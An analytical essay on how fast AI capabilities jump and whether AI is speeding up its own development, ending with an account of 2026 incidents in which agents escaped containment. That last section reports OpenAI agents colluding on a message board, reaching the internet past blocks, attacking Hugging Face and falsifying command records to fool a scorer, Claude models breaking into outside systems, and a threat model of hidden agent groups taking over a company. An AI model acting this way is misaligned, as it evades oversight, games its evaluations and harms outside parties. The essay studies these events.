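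Jumps were also much more common in features that were not the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. For example, the Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds.

### What the base rate says about AI

On average, each trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, or about a 1% chance per decade. The researchers picked trends that looked jumpy, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. However, the average includes long ancient periods with few records, and most jumps came after 1800, so the rate for a modern technology could be higher.

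The number also applies to each trend separately. If AI had a hundred independent skills, each with a 1% chance of a large jump per decade, one of them would jump about every ten years. Real skills are not independent, but a jump in one dangerous skill, such as hacking, still seems more likely than a jump in all skills at once.

The study includes two trends in AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and that trend was only two years old.

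This is weaker evidence for smooth progress than it seems, because ten years is a very long time in AI. Nine years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model. A new system that delivered nine years of progress overnight would not count as a jump in AI Impacts' study, yet even a nine-month jump could be more than defenders could handle. The study is good evidence that jumps of a hundred years' progress are rare, but it offers little evidence about the smaller jumps that matter most after a barrier fails.

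### Smooth scaling and sudden skills

Modern AI has followed a much more regular trend than most technologies. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls steadily as training compute C grows, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05). Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. Regularities like this are called scaling laws.

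Steady gains in prediction can still produce sudden gains on a task, because many tasks fail if any part of them goes wrong. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model cannot correct its mistakes, and every tenfold increase in compute halves its error rate:

| Training compute | Chance of error at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 12% |
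| 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 60% |

A tester who looked only at finished tasks would see almost nothing in the first two models and a useful skill in the fourth.

Researchers have argued about how much of the suddenness is real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples, including three-digit arithmetic. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created the apparent jumps. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for nearly correct answers. When arithmetic answers received partial credit,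 performance improved smoothly with model size.

Later work supports a position between the two. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tests models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even under smoother scoring. Snell and colleagues found in the same year that training small models further on a task can reveal an ability before it would otherwise appear. In some cases this let them predict an ability in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

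Better measurement can give some warning of a sudden skill, but the skill is still sudden for the people it affects. A 20-step break-in to a hospital's computers succeeds only if all 20 steps go right, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the people defending them.

### How large was the Mythos jump?

Across all companies, general capability has recently risen at a nearly steady rate. The research institute Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. As with superconductors, a new method seems to have sped up progress, though this time without much of a jump.

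New models still raise the record unevenly. It rose by 6 points in the three months between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, a gain that would take about five months at the later average rate. It rose by 2 points over the next three and a half months.

The most discussed step came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Claude Opus 4.6. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, those two months brought about six months' worth of progress on Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic also tried to estimate the new trend, but one new model was too little data to establish when it began. Progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6.

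On Epoch's scale, outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index differs because it contains more programming and agent tasks. A simpler explanation, from a commenter on his essay, is that the outside estimate just converts Anthropic's scores so that people can compare them with OpenAI's and Google's. If so, the model was a jump for Anthropic, which had been behind on the index, but not much of one for the industry.

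Mythos Preview was further ahead in hacking. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. This is consistent with the history of older technologies, which suggests that narrow measures jump more than broad ones.

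Todd also proposed a way to test whether Mythos Preview was as far ahead as Anthropic's index implied. If it was, it should complete tasks of about six hours with 80% reliability, compared with one hour for Opus 4.6. The figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's report was 3.1 hours, which is a large gain for two months but only about half the length the index implied.

Training compute may explain part of the jump. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that the model was about five times as large. An unusually big training run brings forward progress that would have come later, and a company can't increase its compute that much every few months. But price is weak evidence of size, since a company with an exceptional model can charge more for it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that the training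 run used about 10^27 operations, close to the industry's long-run trend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but kept the details secret.

Judging by the models that followed, the jump in the spring was more likely a one-off step than a lasting change of pace. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, back on the older trend. It later reported that Mythos 5 was on the expected trend in AI research and only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. Whether progress sped up for other reasons later in the year is a separate question that can't be settled from larger training runs alone.

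### Mathematics in 2026

A much bigger jump than Mythos's happened in mathematics. In mid-2025, the best AI systems won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months. This was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. By AI Impacts' method, the change is easy to convert. Mathematicians had been solving fewer than one of these problems a year, so 32 solutions are worth at least 34 years of earlier progress. They took half a year, which makes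 the jump more than 33 years.

AI's gains were not limited to counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs of general statements. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Part of the explanation is the same as for aeroplanes and the Atlantic. A list of famous open problems contains only problems that the best mathematicians have failed to solve. AI can improve for years on easier mathematics without solving any of them, and once it passes the best mathematicians, many come within reach together. The straight line on Epoch's index suggests that solving them did not require an equally large jump in general ability. But some of the most important results came from unreleased models, so nobody outside the companies can tell exactly how far ahead of the trend those models were.

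Using the systems was also very cheap. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which the paper very roughly estimates cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost no more than the successful ones, the total was at most about $4 million. The model made no progress on nine problems out of ten, but it attempted so many that the rest made 6 October perhaps the most productive day in the history of mathematics.

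OpenAI did not try especially hard to get its new mathematical results. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, most of them came from a single prompt, which told the model to solve the problem even if it was supposed to be open. Ninety of the problems were on a list of the 500 most important in mathematics. The ability must have existed for at least a short time before anyone used it on this scale, so some of the jump came from the decision to use it.

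### What a pause can store up

Besides unused ability, a barrier that limits development can create another kind of overhang. Suppose a two-year law bans training runs larger than the current record, and the largest run would otherwise have grown fourfold a year. If companies keep buying chips as before, the first run after the ban can be 16 times as large as the old record. The new model may be no better than the one that would have existed by then without the ban, but people would not have seen the models in between. Christiano's case for continuous progress depends on those models providing warnings and defences.

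If companies bought fewer chips during the ban and their stock grew by only 50% a year, the first run afterwards would be 2.25 times as large instead of 16 times. Research on algorithms would also slow if researchers could not test ideas in large experiments.

How far AI could jump after a pause ends depends on what the pause covers. Under a ban on large training runs, companies might keep buying chips to serve customers, then move many of them to training as soon as the ban ended. Limits on chip production would prevent most of this but would be harder to agree on. A ban that also stopped research would let less software progress build up, but a secret project could take advantage of the halt in others' research.

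Developers can still improve existing models after the main stage of training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated the gains from methods such as giving a model a web browser, prompting it better, letting it choose the best of several answers and training it further on selected examples. They compared these methods by estimating how much extra training compute would have improved the model's benchmark scores by the same amount.

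Most of the methods improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Further training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If the compute used in leading training runs grows fourfold a year, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of growth and a twentyfold gain about 26 months. The gains from different methods overlap, so multiplying them would overstate their combined effect. Developers now apply many of these methods before release, which may leave less to gain afterwards.

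Hardly any of this requires a large data centre, so someone who steals a model could do it too. Suppose a developer tests a model in January and finds that it cannot carry out a complete cyberattack, and somebody steals the weights in February. By December, new agent software that anyone can download may have raised the model's chance of completing every step from 1% to 36%, without anyone training a new model. The developer can repeat the test with the new software, but if the model now completes the attack, the developer cannot take back the stolen copy.

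## How much has AI already sped up its own development?

One strong model, such as Mythos Preview, can beat the trend for many reasons. Showing that AI is speeding up its own development requires evidence that progress has stayed faster for months and that AI is the main cause. Evidence on both points emerged in autumn 2026, nearly all of it from inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Two ways to measure progress

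METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of computing tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why METR uses human working time. Models soon master any single test, and their scores on the next, harder test aren't comparable with their old ones. METR's original study put three sets of tasks on one scale, from jobs of a few seconds to research problems that could take an expert eight hours.

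The measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR attributed the 50% estimate's upper limit of over 20 hours to limited test data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam's critique of such measures, gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours, somewhat above the Forecasting Research Institute's figure.

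The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure, on which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in November 2026. Points on the index have no obvious meaning, but Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He inferred this from scores on other tests, so the estimate could be badly wrong if the relationship between those scores and task length has changed.

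Both measures rely mostly on tasks a computer can grade, which leaves out a lot of ordinary work. A single index score also hides differences between fields. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models are better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their overall scores suggest.

Whether AI progress has accelerated can depend on the measure. Epoch AI checked four measures, and three showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived. On those three, reasoning models then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration.

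### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power, staffing and the use of AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not give them unrestricted access to the models.

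Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also made a broader judgement using evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

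The estimate moves a good deal with the choice of data and method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, picks out two of the alternatives in this table:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with its newest unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Index with other companies' models added | 1.4 times |
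| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |

The unreleased models make the case that AI development has sped up much stronger. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without them, one could still argue that Mythos brought a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

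METR said it might be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, and models may have improved less at everything else. But some growth rates had risen again very recently, and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

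Still, it would be hard to explain away the whole change. Even the estimate that includes other companies' models is well above 1, and METR had seen further evidence, which it was not free to describe.

### How much of the change is due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as an explanation for the speed-up. It tentatively estimated that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, although other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Employees said that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, but METR saw signs that this would soon change.

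Companies spend money on chips for experiments as well as for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Ten times the labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, and also having ten times the research compute would make it ten times as fast. If Anthropic did expand its research compute in step with AI's help, AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

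Tadepalli infers this expansion from Anthropic's incentives, so it is only a possibility. The expansion would matter after a barrier fails because someone who steals the model would get the automated labour without the extra chips. OpenAI also gives compute a large role in its own progress. Its models' ability to predict text improved much faster in 2026, and the company credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

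In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the whole company's.

People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. They thought the tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, so the trial is weak evidence of their value, but it is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

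Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, reached a similar number with a different method. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that capability grows through both better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose training compute keeps growing at its usual pace. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms must then improve three times as fast as before if they normally contribute half of that progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they normally contribute two thirds.

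Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must speed up by the square of the gain in algorithmic progress. Cotra estimates that this requires labour to be four to nine times faster, which she raises to about ten because ideas have also been getting harder to find more quickly. That is close to the employees' figure of 12, but her calculation assumes that AI caused most of the doubling. If extra research compute caused much of it, as Tadepalli suggests, the required gain in labour is considerably smaller.

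Outsiders cannot settle this question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it had removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but did not want to give rivals a roadmap. METR conceded that the public has to rely on METR's own judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

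The missing evidence includes the analysis behind METR's forecast. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in the result.

### What OpenAI's agents can do unaided

OpenAI has published much more about daily research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from 18 November, estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks on their own:

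| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success varies widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching runs, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

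People still supply most of the important ideas. When researchers named the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers on the main stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

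OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents are worth ten without them, a gain of about 1.7 times. This is so far below the 12 times reported at Anthropic that the wording of the question probably explains much of the difference.

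OpenAI's overall progress has sped up only slightly. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the capabilities index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points. Anthropic's pace may therefore have doubled partly because the company was catching up, so its doubling doesn't show that the whole industry has sped up as much.

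### Does real work lag behind the benchmarks?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the gap between benchmarks and real research. He calculates that agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Horizons estimated from the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Part of the gap was expected, because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast, but Naam's gaps are several times larger than that.

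He seems to be right about the size of the gap, and METR accepts that its findings may not carry over to messy work. His claim that the gap keeps growing is less certain. In OpenAI's figures, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points in March and 11 in October. The rise from 23% to 46% on the shorter tasks therefore corresponds to about two doublings of task length in seven months, or one every three and a half months. That is slightly faster than the long-run benchmark trend, which implies one about every four months.

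This calculation is rough, and changes in the tasks researchers delegate could distort it. It also uses a lower success rate and a longer period than Naam's comparison, which runs from June to October. But it suggests that agents have been improving at real work about as fast as the older benchmark trend, even if they have fallen further behind the steeper forecasts Naam criticises.

An agent also doesn't have to be reliable to speed up research, as long as researchers can check its work quickly. Suppose it fails half the time at a task that would take a researcher three hours, and the researcher needs ten minutes to check the result. Trying the agent first cuts the researcher's average time from three hours to one hour and 40 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division of labour, in which Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment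 but is much worse at choosing goals.

Naam's argument weakens the 1.9 figure more, since the figure comes from the kind of benchmark he distrusts. If models are improving faster mainly on tasks with checkable answers, the figure may overstate how much sooner they will be able to run a research programme. Data as detailed as OpenAI's would help to show whether this is the case, and Naam reasonably complains that Anthropic has not released any.

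### A threshold that is hard to see

Anthropic had made a commitment that depended on this measurement. Under the July 2026 version of its safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, progress counts as dramatically accelerated if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI and not from compute or other inputs.

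METR (2026) had already criticised how Anthropic judged such questions when it reviewed the company's February risk report in May. METR found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. It also found that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

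In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company was even more doubtful in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and objected that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

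In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. On 10 November, the company said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

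The amended filing came nearly three months after the August report. At twice the old pace, that would be enough time for almost six months of ordinary progress. Nobody can say exactly when Anthropic crossed the threshold, or even be certain that it has, because METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and the policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier rate, which METR's baseline may not be. But a company can evidently spend months close to such a threshold while telling the public it is below it.

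Some delay is unavoidable because a rate takes time to measure. At 14 points a year, a developer gains 3.5 points on the index in three months, and at double that pace it gains 7. A single unusually good model could account for that 3.5-point difference. A company can act sooner by counting expected as well as observed progress, but only if it is willing to act on a forecast.

Acting on a safety threshold may also slow research less than it appears to. In August, OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure environments. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allotted to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59% the following week, and that other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

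A company is likely to notice that it has crossed the threshold before outsiders do. Most of the evidence for Anthropic's acceleration comes from models that the public could not use and from records that METR saw by invitation. A developer that kept such models and records private could double its pace for months, and its released models might show only an occasional good result.

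## What escaped AI agents did in 2026 and how soon people noticed

The companies that found it hard to say how fast their AI was improving were also slow to notice what some of it was doing. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Investigators have reconstructed the attack almost hour by hour, and their reconstruction is the best record so far of how fast AI agents can act after containment fails. Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute have reported smaller incidents, some of which took months to come to light.

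### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI meant these agents to work separately. Its technical report on the incident traces their communication back to 12 May, when an agent in training needed a file that was missing from its task. The agent left a note on an internal server asking whether another agent had the file. Other agents found notes there and began adding their own. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet, despite OpenAI's attempt to block access. Around that time, a team at the company noticed both the notes and the internet access.

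On 11 June, OpenAI began training the research model that later drove the attack, and this model could benefit from notes that earlier models had left (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were passing notes, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The agents' traffic then brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, wiped the notes and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than two days after the repair and about a day at most after the tests restarted.

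OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. People at the company had seen the notes more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know that the agents had a message board or why it mattered.

### Five days in July

The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it. Afterwards, the company let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. The main events, from their report and OpenAI's,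 went as follows:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on what becomes the main message board |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July, about 05:00 | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares working logins for Hugging Face accounts |
| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent first gets internal data out of Hugging Face's servers |
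| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs its own commands on those servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents' runs end at the same moment |
| 12 July, by about 05:00 | Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face's reconstruction records the last action |

The board gained 53 active agents in its first three hours but only 23 in the next three. Much of the later growth came when OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

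The agents also changed direction quickly. When the first internal data came out of Hugging Face early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board had taken part in work targeting the company. By that afternoon, most of the board's traffic was about the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% quickly joined in.

Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the daily count rose from 1,135 actions on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds.

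The decline probably had little to do with anyone's defences. The investigators identified eleven agents as the main coordinators, and all eleven had stopped by early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. The remaining agents carried on, and shortly after midnight on 13 July they downloaded some of Hugging Face's private source code. Hugging Face shut them out later that day.

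Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July, when the company did not know whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still active inside OpenAI. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of the company's underlying machines.

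On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July. It reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, then found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July.

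### What the incident measured

The incident shows how quickly agents that are already running can find one another and join a common effort. It provides little evidence of how quickly an AI system could multiply, because the agents did not copy their own weights, unlike models in self-copying experiments. Their number depended on how many OpenAI launched, and only a small minority of those found the board. An escaped system on outside hardware would not have a developer starting thousands of new agents for it, but it also would not risk having a developer's computers end its runs in the middle of an attack.

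Conditions at OpenAI also made cooperation unusually easy. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The agents had similar tasks and used the same server. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at hard tasks and to work with other agents. Agents from several companies, with different goals and no shared server, might take much longer to organise.

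The agents were trying to pass the test. Many of its 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden text for any task, and they could have had a perfect score on 9 July by handing in the answers. But from reading a paper about the test, they wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had found the text. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer.

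This makes the agents look less capable than the speed of the attack suggests, but it also means the damage doesn't show how much they could have done. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be about such tests. A group that wanted to destroy data or demand a ransom could have used the same access differently.

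### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would examine. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the attack on the company's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000.

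The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used AI agents to help read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made a number of mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that they were deliberately misleading. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records, because the agents in them had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. The false records that the investigators found were obviously trials, but a careful forgery would have been harder to spot.

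These weaknesses affect the report's claims about motives more than its claims about speed. The message count comes from a copy of the board itself, and the investigators' and OpenAI's times for the same steps in the attack differ by only a few minutes. Both used OpenAI's data, so their agreement is not fully independent, but Hugging Face also checked its timeline against its own server logs.

### More than halfway to a takeover?

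Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a personal view that goes well beyond the joint report. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known cheating involved single agents altering tests or opening answer files. She felt that the attack was more than halfway from that to a full AI takeover, which she expects would begin with a takeover of the AI company.

In her account, another jump of this size could lead agents to keep a hidden group running inside the company. She thought leading agents would probably be able to do this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The group could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed over more and more of its work. Her six-month estimate covers only the ability to keep a hidden group running, not these later steps.

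Cotra's "halfway" is a qualitative comparison of how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they deceived. The remaining half may be much harder, because a hidden group would have to fool people for months, while these agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. But an event on 19 July, after the investigators' cut-off, supports her concern. Agents running a different research model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The effort thus continued after the original agents were gone, though there is no sign that they had planned this.

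Critics put more weight on what people had done. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argues that neither OpenAI's incident nor Anthropic's would have happened without prompting, and that it is unclear whether models are escaping on their own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) stresses that models are more capable of such operations when developers remove the safeguards. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure everything the models could do. In a later test, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside their task.

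The critics are right that an ordinary customer's agent would have been much less likely to do this. But OpenAI had lowered only some of the barriers, and the agents reached the internet even though it intended to keep them off. The missing filters also affect how often such attacks start more than how fast they proceed. Somebody who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters too, so OpenAI's test conditions may be fairly realistic for judging speed after a failure.

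### Incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after the admission, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Two had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and the company was still trying to reach the third.

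The models had internet access because of a setup mistake, not because they had broken out. Anthropic had said in its instructions that there was no access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The site's automatic security systems then removed it. In another, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic later reran that moment many times, the model usually continued the attack, so stopping may have been luck.

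Anthropic's first search also missed a case, a fourth break-in that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The company found it in August while collecting records for METR, and disclosed it on 9 September after a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts had turned up nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, Claude worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run and did not try to hide what it had done.

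Delays continued after the July reviews, including in a smaller incident. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, along with other unintended actions on real websites.

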